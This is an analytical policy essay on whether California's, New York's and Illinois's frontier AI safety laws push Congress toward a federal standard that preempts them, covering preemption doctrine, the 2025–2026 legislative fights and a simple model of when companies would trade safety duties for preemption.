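# State AI laws as pressure for a federal frontier AI safety standard

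## Federal preemption and the state frontier AI laws

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate artificial intelligence. By December 2026, Congress had passed no law on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, while California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. The Trump administration and several of the largest AI companies wanted a single national set of rules instead. Congress can impose one because federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

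Some supporters of the state laws expected this wish for uniformity to work in their favour. They thought state laws would drive AI companies to ask Congress for a single national law, and that Congress would override the state laws only if it replaced them with binding federal safety rules. This theory raises three questions: whether the companies wanted federal rules or only an end to the state ones, whether Congress offered any federal rules, and, if it did, whether the state laws were the cause.

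### How federal law overrides state law

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same matter under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two ways this can happen. Congress can state in a statute which state laws it preempts. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute that doesn't mention it, when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves the states no room to regulate, when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

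The effect of an express preemption clause depends heavily on its wording. Congress can add a savings clause, which shields named kinds of state law from preemption. If Congress drafts the preemption clause broadly and includes no savings clause, states cannot count on courts to preserve their laws. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues show that it has applied this presumption inconsistently. Since a 2016 decision, several federal appeals courts have stopped applying it to express clauses.

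AI safety depends most on what Congress puts in place of the state law. Suppose a state requires every large AI developer to hire an outside auditor once a year.

Congress might then set a federal floor, or national minimum, by requiring an audit every two years and leaving states free to demand more. A state's yearly audit rule would survive, and developers in states that had no audit rule would now face an audit every two years. The Clean Water Act sets this kind of floor, and ChangeLab Solutions cites it as a law that displaces weaker state pollution standards and permits stricter ones. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, the Center for American Progress recommends a federal floor for AI, with states free to go further as new harms appear.

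Congress might instead set a ceiling by requiring an audit every two years and barring states from requiring more. That would override the state's yearly requirement and halve the developer's audits. But "ceiling" describes only who may set the rules, so a federal ceiling can also be stricter than the state law it overrides. If Congress required an audit every six months and barred states from adding to it, the state's rule would still be overridden, but the developer would face twice as many audits as the state had required.

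People with very different aims have called for "one national standard". President Trump's executive order of December 2025 sought a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The sponsors of a July 2026 House bill also promised a uniform standard, but with independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). A Senate draft went further on both preemption and oversight. It would override state AI laws and let the federal government stop a model's release, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

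Finally, Congress might forbid the states to require audits and require none itself. This is bare preemption. The term also covers replacing the state law with something much weaker, such as a duty to post a one-page safety statement. The line between a lax ceiling and bare preemption is blurry, because people will disagree about when a federal duty is comparable to the state duty it replaces.

The best-known attempt at bare preemption was a moratorium, a ban for a set period on states making or enforcing AI laws. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, traces the ten-year version that the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July 2025. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as replacing the state laws with "essentially nothing". But a temporary override is not necessarily bare. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House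 proposal that would have lapsed after three years and included federal duties for developers.

### The three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, and large developers to also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

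Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text drops some of what the legislature had passed and closely tracks the California law.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the other two state laws in most respects but adds the country's first requirement for a yearly independent audit. DLA Piper (2026) reports that this requirement starts on 1 January 2028.

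All three laws descend from California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that year. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus on extreme risks from frontier AI. It would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms and required them to build in a way to shut their models down completely. Wiener then introduced SB 53, which dropped the liability and shutdown provisions and focused on disclosure.

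The laws reach very few companies. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which statutes usually identify by the amount of computation used in training. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the California law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computational operations, including any later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties. New York's legislature first passed a test based on spending at least $100 million on computing, but the final RAISE Act also uses the $500 million revenue threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

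### Why one state's law can bind companies nationwide

These companies sell the same models in every state. Brookings considers them unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states, and points to California's consumer privacy law as a precedent. The duties in question also have effects beyond the state that imposes them. A safety framework on a company's website is public in every state, and an audit of how a company follows its own safety procedures covers procedures that serve all its customers.

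A rule about sales inside one state would have less effect outside it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model in New York if it posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A company could have complied by withholding that model from New Yorkers and changing nothing elsewhere. The final laws rely mainly on disclosure, which probably gives them more national reach than a local ban would have had, even if each demands less.

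A company could in theory avoid a state's law by leaving the state, but it would have to end almost all its activity there. DLA Piper notes that the RAISE Act covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, while the California and Illinois laws specify no minimum level of activity in the state. Leaving would also be expensive. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states hold about 20% of the US population but roughly 40% of the country's AI market. The estimate comes from sponsors and may be generous, but most of the major AI companies operate in California, and any of them seems unlikely to leave over a disclosure law.

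Since one state can bind the industry, several states can create a patchwork, a set of differing rules that a company must meet at the same time. Lawyers disagree on whether the frontier safety laws amount to one. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) told clients of the law firm Skadden that the Illinois act adds to an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the same three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as, in effect, a national compliance standard.

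The second description seems more accurate for the core duties. The laws are similar partly because of industry lobbying. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), lobbyists negotiated changes to the RAISE Act on the ground that state bills should be uniform. California has also tried to limit duplication through SB 53, which lets the state accept compliance with comparable federal standards in place of a second filing. The remaining differences, chiefly the reporting deadlines and the Illinois audits, appear to be matters of degree. A company that meets the strictest version of each duty should satisfy all three states.

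The more closely states copy one another's laws, the less of a patchwork companies have to complain about, which is a slight problem for the theory that state laws create pressure for a federal standard. The Center for American Progress argues that Congress tends to act when legal conflicts actually arise. Its example is the 1990s, when courts reached contradictory decisions about whether online platforms were liable for what their users posted, and the confusion helped produce the federal law known as Section 230. The three state frontier AI laws have not created such a conflict.

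Much of the complaint about a patchwork concerns state AI laws that don't target frontier models. Minnesota and Texas, for instance, restrict political deepfakes close to an election. *The Politics of AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2026) counts about 250 bills on government use of AI alone, introduced in more than 40 states in 2025. A proposal to override "state AI laws" may cover all such laws or only the rules on frontier models, and its chances in Congress depend partly on its scope.

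### Why an override usually needs 60 Senate votes

Senate rules require 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills, which lets a minority hold them up. Neither party held 60 seats in 2025 or 2026, so a bill to override state AI laws needed support from both.

The main way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold is budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass measures on taxes and spending. A provision has to concern the budget, and a ban on state AI laws does not obviously do so. The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium tried to make it fit by tying it to federal broadband money. The Center for American Progress attributes the moratorium's 99–1 defeat largely to the resulting drafting problems, and warns against reading the vote as proof that nearly every senator opposes overriding the states. Any successor would need 60 votes unless it also went through reconciliation.

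Because of that arithmetic, the Senate bill that drew the most attention in the autumn of 2026 was bipartisan. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. People who spoke to Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* called it the only option with a chance before 2027. Democrats will control both chambers from January after winning the November 2026 midterms, so they will lead the next negotiation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, treats a federal standard as possible in the new Congress but expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections. A bill will still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

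### Timeline

- 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- 20 March 2026: The White House asks Congress to preempt "burdensome" state AI laws, as reported in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026).
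- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan publish a draft of the Great American AI Act, with a three-year override of state laws on model development.
- 6 July 2026: Governor Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 14 September 2026: Stan reports on the Senate draft that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.
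- December 2026: Congress has still passed no federal frontier AI standard, and Democrats prepare to take over both chambers in January.

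## Who expected state laws to bring about a federal standard

Supporters of the state laws have made four different claims about how those laws relate to federal action:

- The forcing claim: state laws will make AI companies want a single national law badly enough to accept one with real safety content.
- The model claim: when Congress writes a federal law, it will copy the state laws.
- The gap-filling claim: states must protect people until Congress acts.
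- The de facto standard claim: companies will follow the rules of a few large states everywhere, which will give the country a national standard without Congress.

A person can hold all four claims, but they suggest different attitudes towards preemption. Someone who only wants to fill a gap loses little if Congress passes a law as strong as the state's. Someone who thinks state law already governs the whole industry has less reason to give up that law. Only the forcing claim implies that supporters of state laws can accept preemption in exchange for something else.

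Before 2026, few people seem to have claimed publicly that state laws would force a federal standard. The laws' sponsors mostly said they were filling a gap. The writer who set out the argument most fully thought the laws probably would not lead to a federal standard.

### Filling a gap

When Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, federal AI policy rested largely on an executive order. He argued in Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI* that only a statute could make safety standards reliably binding, and that without one "we need to act at the state level". He also told KQED, in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, that a unified federal law would be preferable but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one.

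Wiener did not predict that California's bill would lead Congress to pass a federal standard. In October 2025, after SB 53 had become law, Wiener told two law scholars that an effective federal law would be ideal, "but I'm not holding my breath" (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025, *Scaling Laws*). Wiener's examples were net neutrality and data privacy. California passed laws on both in 2018, and seven years later Congress had not legislated on either. Wiener offered this as a reason for states to act, but it is also evidence against the claim that state laws push Congress to act, because both California laws regulated companies that operate nationwide.

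Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, made a similar argument. When several House Democrats criticised the bill in 2024, Encode's Sunny Gandhi accused them in *Setting the Record Straight* of obstructing a state while Congress was "mired in gridlock". In 2025 Encode opposed the moratorium, arguing that Americans would lose state protections and get no federal ones in return.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork, but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also gave the commercial reason that competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes if they had no legal duty to disclose. Anthropic said it already followed the practices that SB 53 would make compulsory. A company that already follows them doesn't need a state law to push it towards federal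 safety rules, so the claim that state laws create this pressure must mainly be about Anthropic's competitors.

The legal scholar Peter Salib gave the bluntest version of the gap-filling claim in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, published in June 2025. Salib was answering critics who agreed that AI might cause disasters but wanted Congress to deal with them. Salib predicted no federal action on AI safety "anytime soon" because the Trump administration opposed it, and concluded that New York should enact the RAISE Act, which other states could then copy. The argument did not depend on the act influencing Congress.

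### Providing a model

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, also called it a stopgap. He wrote in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that Congress should set federal standards and that "until they do, states must act". But he expected the states to influence what Congress eventually did. In an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), he said it would be "a failure" if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. He thought states would try out policies and drop the bad ones, and the best might become federal law. States could also do this faster than Congress, which passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774.

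Bores said that this process would "drive a federal conversation". He expected Congress to learn from the states' experience. His wording resembles the forcing claim, but his account did not involve companies wanting to escape state rules.

Once SB 53 was in force, Wiener argued more explicitly that it should be a model for federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports his view that the law would make a good national standard. In *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), he said that federal transparency rules "must build on" SB 53 and should also require developers to publish complete model specs, the documents that set out how their models should behave. Wiener and Bores were both running for Congress by then, so each had an interest in presenting a state law as the first step towards a federal one.

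The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, saw the state laws as a possible blueprint for a federal framework that would preempt them. But its *Toward a Federal Framework* also observed that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice had passed. A federal law modeled on those that passed would therefore also be modest.

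Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected to SB 53 as a federal model. It called the law a good first step but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. SB 53 has no systematic check on whether companies keep their commitments and no minimum standard for what they must commit to. Wiener accepted the second point in the October 2025 discussion, acknowledging that a developer with no safety policy may comply by saying so and that he was relying on public embarrassment to prevent that. The group also worried that a federal copy would become outdated, because Congress might take years to amend it, while California's legislature can amend its own law fairly easily. Any federal version would therefore need an agency with power to update it. For stronger provisions, the group pointed to audit bills in Illinois and Michigan and to the release ban that New York's legislature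 had put in the RAISE Act.

### Setting a national standard without Congress

The claim that a state AI law could become a de facto national standard is older than any of these bills. *A California Effect for Artificial Intelligence*, a research summary from around 2022, explored which kinds of AI rules companies would follow nationwide if California adopted them. It described the appeal as "federal-level impact" from state-level effort. It estimated the chance of nationwide compliance at about 80% for privacy rules on training data and for risk-based rules like the European Union's, but at about 20% for rules based on the amount of computation used in training. The last estimate may not apply to SB 53, which uses computation only to decide which developers it covers.

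*The $100 Million Tell*, published in the newsletter nomadsvagabonds, urged supporters of regulation to "lean into the California Effect", since a win in one large market could set the default for every market. Phillips-Robins and Singer reported in July 2025 that state legislators hoped their bills might become national standards if Congress did nothing.

The Illinois law is most closely associated with the idea that state laws would bring about a federal standard. According to the California State Senate, its authors include State Senator Mary Edly-Allen. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026) said the law explicitly sought "a state-driven national standard in the absence of federal action". Caleb Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports such laws, and wrote this a month after the law was signed, so it is weaker evidence than a sponsor's statement from before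 the signing. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had meanwhile adopted a related plan under the name "reverse federalism".

Opponents believed national control had been the aim all along. The most persistent were Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, they accused legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". They said Newsom habitually signed AI bills meant to have nationwide effects. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* cited President Trump's warning that a single state could set a "lowest common denominator" for everyone.

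Frazier put a milder version of this to Wiener in October 2025. Sponsors of state bills said they would prefer Congress to act, but some also said openly that they wanted to change how AI companies behaved nationwide, which Frazier called an intended "Sacramento effect". Wiener agreed that SB 53 had national impacts, but said its purpose was to protect Californians from companies doing business in the state. The podcast's other host, Alan Rozenshtein, thought this answer missed the point, because the way a company builds a frontier model affects people in Minnesota as much as people in California. He saw that as a reason for Congress to handle the issue.

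Frazier and Thierer were right about the effect, as Wiener admitted, but their claim about the motive was weaker. Wiener and Bores had said repeatedly that they would prefer a federal law, although they risked nothing by saying so while Congress showed no sign of passing one.

### Forcing a trade

Among the sponsors, Bores came closest to claiming that state laws would force a federal standard. In a radio interview published in KAXE's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025), Bores told people worried about a patchwork of laws that Congress should pass a national standard, calling this "a simple solution." That gives opponents of state laws a way to get rid of them. But Bores was arguing about what Congress should do, and did not predict that companies would accept safety rules in order to get a national standard passed.

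Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in November 2025 that the moratorium's defeat had shown Congress was unlikely to preempt state laws without putting something in their place. Republicans who wanted to try again through ordinary legislation needed the votes of seven Democratic senators, and would have to offer them some substantive AI policy. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, called this an opportunity for people who had waited years for federal rules. Bullock also warned that banning state laws first would reduce Congress's incentive to make "a preemption-for-policy trade" later, which assumes that state laws supply part of that incentive.

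Yet Bullock thought it would most likely come to nothing, because Congress was too polarised and the interest groups too far apart. Bullock also noted that the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on AI developers. If so, developers had little reason to concede much to be rid of them. Bullock credited one state law, Colorado's AI Act, with creating real political pressure. Critics found that law burdensome, but it concerns discrimination by AI systems, not frontier safety, and the pressure it created was for broad preemption. When a House draft did offer a trade in 2026, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft harmful on balance because it preempted too much.

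The case of Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump administration, gives the forcing claim more support. During the fight over SB 1047, Ball and two co-authors drafted a federal bill to preempt such laws. One of the co-authors announced it in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*, writing that stopping SB 1047 was "not enough". By autumn 2025 Ball was proposing a trade. Large developers would have to publish their approach to frontier risks and their model specs, while states would be barred for three years from passing AI laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball presents the federal duties as a modest concession in return for preemption and says that the duty on frontier risks builds on SB 53.

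Ball, a leading critic of state AI regulation, was now offering federal safety duties in return for preemption, as the forcing claim would predict. But state laws were only part of the reason. Ball also cited evidence that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which would justify some disclosure whether or not any state had legislated. The proposal is also little evidence of what developers would accept, since Ball is a writer, not a company.

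Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, backed the same general trade but wanted safety advocates to get more from it. Leicht thought that writing SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to win them over, since they already had SB 53 and did not expect to lose it. They would need something like government testing of models before release. Leicht used the phrase "forcing function" for public concern about jobs and children rather than state laws. Leicht argued that this concern was growing so fast that both safety advocates and their pro-industry opponents would soon lose influence, and should settle while they could.

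A few weeks later, Leicht used the phrase again in *The Night Before Preemption*, this time for the leaked draft of Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Leicht read the leak as an attempt to push Congress into action, because Congress would not act while the alternative was "the cozy status quo of state-level legislation". This comes close to denying that state laws force Congress to set a federal standard, since California's law was already enacted and, in Leicht's view, Congress was comfortable with that.

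The shortage of public statements is only weak evidence about what people privately expected. Leicht argued that talks about a trade had to start quietly, because safety groups that seemed willing to give up state laws would anger their allies and look desperate to their opponents. State legislators also had a reason to stay quiet, because describing a state bill as a way to force Congress to act would have confirmed what Frazier and Thierer were saying.

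### Early doubts

Doubters most often expected pressure from the states to lead to preemption without safety rules. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, show how that could happen. They counted a thousand AI bills in just over four months, most of them in the states, and concluded that Congress should override or pause state regulation. Congress could add "light-touch" rules for frontier models at some point, but they considered the details secondary. They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told senators that week that complying with 50 sets of rules would be very difficult and that one light-touch federal framework was important. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, but the prospect of state rules was already leading a company to ask for uniformity, though not for substantial safety duties.

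Some supporters of regulation worried more about a federal law that only appeared to be a concession. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, argued in their subtitle that weak regulation "is as bad as none". AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* later warned that weak federal rules could have the same effect as a moratorium. Wiener also feared a "watered-down ineffective law" with preemption attached. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the legislative framework that the White House published in March 2026. He welcomed its recognition that Congress has to pass actual policy, but objected that it would override the most important state laws and replace them with almost nothing.

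Kennedy, Okolo and Grillaert (2025), in *Risks of State-Led AI Governance in a Federal Policy Vacuum*, thought that states might be less able than the federal government to resist industry pressure. That would weaken both the forcing claim and the model claim, because a weak state law puts little burden on companies and gives Congress little to copy. SB 53 fits their prediction, since it dropped the liability rules and audits that were in SB 1047, but the 2026 Illinois law counts against it because it includes audits.

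People also disagreed about how likely bare preemption was. State Senator Jerry McNerney of California expected the moratorium to return in another form and urged colleagues to write laws that could withstand it (Wu 2025, *Craft Congress-Proof AI Law, State Senator Says*). Leicht thought by November 2025 that broad preemption with nothing in return was no longer a realistic option, because members of Congress would fear attack ads about harm to children and lost jobs. *Friendly Fire*, from nomadsvagabonds, agreed that each failed attempt made the next one harder to win support for.

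Even if bare preemption cannot pass, Congress may do nothing. Knapp raised a version of this possibility in August 2026, warning that the fight over preemption could block federal safety rules that would otherwise attract broad support. The forcing claim treats preemption as the concession that gets those rules passed. If Knapp is right, state laws may instead have made federal action harder by giving the two sides preemption to fight over.

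### What each claim predicted

| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing | Companies that resisted safety duties accept them in return for preemption, and do so because of state laws | Companies seek only an end to state laws, or accept federal duties for some other reason |
| Model | Federal bills reuse the states' definitions, thresholds and duties | Federal bills start from a different approach, such as government power to block a release |
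| Gap-filling | States legislate while Congress does not, and their supporters give way to a comparable federal law | Supporters fight to keep state laws even when Congress offers duties as strong |
| De facto standard | Companies adopt one set of practices nationwide and more states copy the early laws | State laws diverge, or companies behave differently from state to state |

The same event can fit several of these claims. A federal bill that copied SB 53 would support the model claim, but Congress might have copied it only because the text was available. A company's request for one national law is not good evidence for the forcing claim, since Altman made that request before the first state law passed. The forcing claim would have better support if companies that had wanted a light-touch framework accepted heavier duties when state laws became more costly, rather than after some other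 event, such as a serious AI incident.

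## How state laws could make companies accept federal safety rules

The forcing claim depends on five steps:

1. States pass laws that bind frontier developers.
2. The laws cost developers money, or developers expect stricter ones to follow.
3. Developers ask Congress for one national law that overrides the state laws.
4. Legislators with enough votes to block that law refuse to pass it without safety content.
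5. Developers accept the safety content because they expect to do worse without a deal.

The process can stop at any step. A company might find state laws expensive but lobby governors to soften them instead of going to Congress. Legislators might block a bill and then trade their votes for something unrelated to frontier safety. Research on earlier regulation explains fairly well why an industry would ask for a federal law, but it explains less about why an industry would accept a strict one.

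### Why an industry asks for a federal law

In 1985, the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that companies sometimes lobby for federal regulation because they fear state regulation more. *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2007) summarises their evidence that the car and soft coal industries sought uniform federal standards to override state air pollution laws, which they expected to be inconsistent and to grow stricter. Any single national rule would fix the inconsistency, but it would protect companies from the strictness only if it cost them less than the state laws.

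DeShazo and Freeman call this behaviour "defensive preemption". They used it to explain climate policy in the 2000s, when states limited greenhouse gas emissions and the federal government did little. The state rules gave industry a reason to want a uniform federal law. Environmentalists were dissatisfied with the state rules, so they went to Congress too. Because both sides were asking for federal action, DeShazo and Freeman expected climate legislation based on tradable emissions permits before long.

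Congress did not pass it. In *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, Johnston (2014) blamed regional interests. Most states relied on coal or natural gas for electricity and would have lost from carbon limits, at least at first. Support came mainly from the minority of states with plenty of hydroelectric or nuclear power. This obstacle is probably smaller for frontier AI, because safety rules would fall on a handful of companies rather than on most states' electricity supply. Still, Congress can evidently fail to act even when an industry and its critics both want a federal law.

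Johnston also gave a different explanation for the 1970 Clean Air Act. Heavily polluted states were already regulating, and their industries and workers backed federal minimum standards so that rivals in cleaner, less developed states would face similar costs. An AI company might support federal rules for the same reason, in which case it would want federal minimum standards even without preemption. But the state frontier laws already cover all the large developers, so a federal law would add little to rivals' costs unless it was stricter than those laws.

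State laws may matter simply by putting a subject on Congress's agenda. Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, argues that Congress tends to avoid controversial subjects, but that state politicians can disrupt this habit by regulating businesses, which then ask Congress for relief. Hills thinks businesses seek preemption more consistently than their opponents resist it, so Congress is more likely to debate an issue when businesses are the ones who need a new law. The theory does not predict how strict the resulting law will be.

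In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, studied how Congress had handled new technologies over the past century. They found that it did not usually override state law without replacing it with federal law. Federal regulation was most likely when its supporters could compromise with an industry that feared a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. The best time for a deal seemed to be after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before they became deeply entrenched. In September 2025, they thought AI had not reached that point, because conflicting state rules on model development were plausible but had not yet appeared.

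Federal rules that replace state laws can be strong or weak. When food manufacturers lobbied Congress to override state nutrition-label laws, they got tough federal rules that states could enforce. But when Vermont later required labels on genetically modified food, Congress replaced its law with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute the Vermont outcome partly to broad expert agreement that these foods posed no extra risk. So pressure from states may lead Congress to act, while legislators' view of the danger determines how strict a standard they demand.

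### A model of the company's choice

A simple model can illustrate when a company would accept a federal safety law. None of the scholars above uses this model, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a company must either accept a federal bill that overrides state laws or hold out for bare preemption. Let S be the cost it expects from present and future state laws, F the cost of the federal rules, and q the chance that holding out wins bare preemption. Holding out costs (1 − q) × S on average, because the company pays nothing if it wins bare preemption and S if it doesn't. The company should therefore accept the bill when F is less than (1 − q) × S.

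| Expected cost of state laws (S) | Chance of bare preemption (q) | Highest federal cost the company would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 |

If S is 100 and the chance of bare preemption is 50%, the company would accept federal rules that cost it up to 50. If that chance fell to 10%, it would accept rules that cost it up to 90. But if the state laws cost only 10 and the chance stayed at 10%, it would accept rules that cost it no more than 9.

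S therefore limits what any deal can contain. A company that expects state laws to cost 10 will not accept federal rules that cost 11, even if it has no hope of bare preemption. Mild state laws can make companies accept only mild federal rules, unless companies fear that stricter state laws are coming.

That fear could greatly increase the pressure on companies. Suppose existing state laws cost a company 10, and it sees a one-in-five chance that states will add stricter rules costing another 200. Then S is 10 + 0.2 × 200, or 50, and with q at 0.1 the company would accept federal rules costing up to 45. In this example, 40 of the 50 comes from laws that no state has passed. Failed bills such as SB 1047 could add to the pressure by showing companies what legislators might try again. But CSIS found that the strictest state proposals have so far failed, which gives companies some reason to think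 the chance is low.

Stricter state laws can also backfire, because a state that goes much further than the others gives supporters of bare preemption a better argument, as Vermont did. If a harsh new law raised S from 100 to 150 but also raised q from 0.1 to 0.5, the most a company would accept would fall from 90 to 75.

### Whether companies have behaved as if state laws are costly

*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, a 2026 essay, argues that AI companies have acted as if they can live with state laws. If the patchwork were as dangerous as many in the industry said, they would have named federal safeguards they could accept and traded them for preemption. Instead, industry advocates began with the ten-year moratorium. The essay adds that venture capitalists put $211 billion into US AI start-ups in 2025, 85% more than the year before.

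The investment figure is weak evidence, because an industry can grow quickly and still find a law costly. The opening demand could also have another explanation, since even a company facing expensive state laws would hold out if it thought it had a good chance of bare preemption. That explanation becomes less convincing if companies keep refusing to trade after several defeats. The essay concedes that compliance costs could eventually rise enough to make the industry accept a deal.

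Its best evidence comes from data privacy. In 2022, a House committee voted 53–2 for a bill that would have overridden state privacy laws and limited the personal data that companies could collect. Advertisers had called for a federal privacy law for years but opposed the bill's limits on data. Technology companies objected to letting individuals sue and to exemptions that preserved some state laws. The bill never got a floor vote. In the model's terms, F was too high for these companies, and the exemptions meant they would still have paid part of S.

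### What preemption is worth to a company

In the model, a federal law removes the whole cost of state law, but few bills would do that. A federal floor may be good policy, but companies have little reason to make concessions for it because stricter state laws would still apply. An override that expires after three years, as in the 2026 House draft, is worth less to a company than a permanent one.

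The range of state laws that a bill overrides matters at least as much. Bullock argues that preemption should be about as broad as the federal rules that come with it. For example, Congress might require transparency and protect whistleblowers at frontier developers, and override only the state laws that do the same. This would be a fair exchange, but it might not interest companies much, because they would still face state rules on matters such as hiring and children's use of chatbots.

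Companies should be willing to accept stricter federal rules in return for a broader override, because it would remove more of their costs. But a broader override would also threaten laws that other people care about, which would add to the opposition in Congress. According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Trump supporters such as Steve Bannon and left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders had united against a blanket moratorium.

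### How failed overrides raise the price

Each failed attempt at bare preemption should lower q and so make companies willing to concede more. After the second failure, in December 2025, Transformer predicted that the industry would "be forced to concede far more ground" in the next round. It saw an early sign of this when Nathan Leamer, who ran an advocacy group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a federal framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier.

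The effect is limited if state laws cost companies little. When S is 100, a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the highest acceptable federal cost from 50 to 90. When S is 10, the same fall raises it only from 5 to 9. Defeats in Congress can stop companies from expecting relief from state laws without accepting federal rules in return, but they cannot make companies accept costly federal rules to escape state laws that cost them little.

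Companies may also hope to get rid of state AI laws without Congress. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override them. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) says the commission probably lacks the authority to do this. But a company that was more optimistic about these routes would have a reason to keep holding out against federal safety rules after a defeat in Congress.

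Bare preemption that imposes no federal duties at all also faces a legal obstacle. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. But a modest federal duty might satisfy the Court.

### What happens when states copy one another

Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 so closely that developers did not face the substantial extra burden supporters of preemption had predicted. Like California, New York can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, which further reduces duplication. Phillips-Robins and Singer thought many companies were unlikely to lobby aggressively against such transparency rules.

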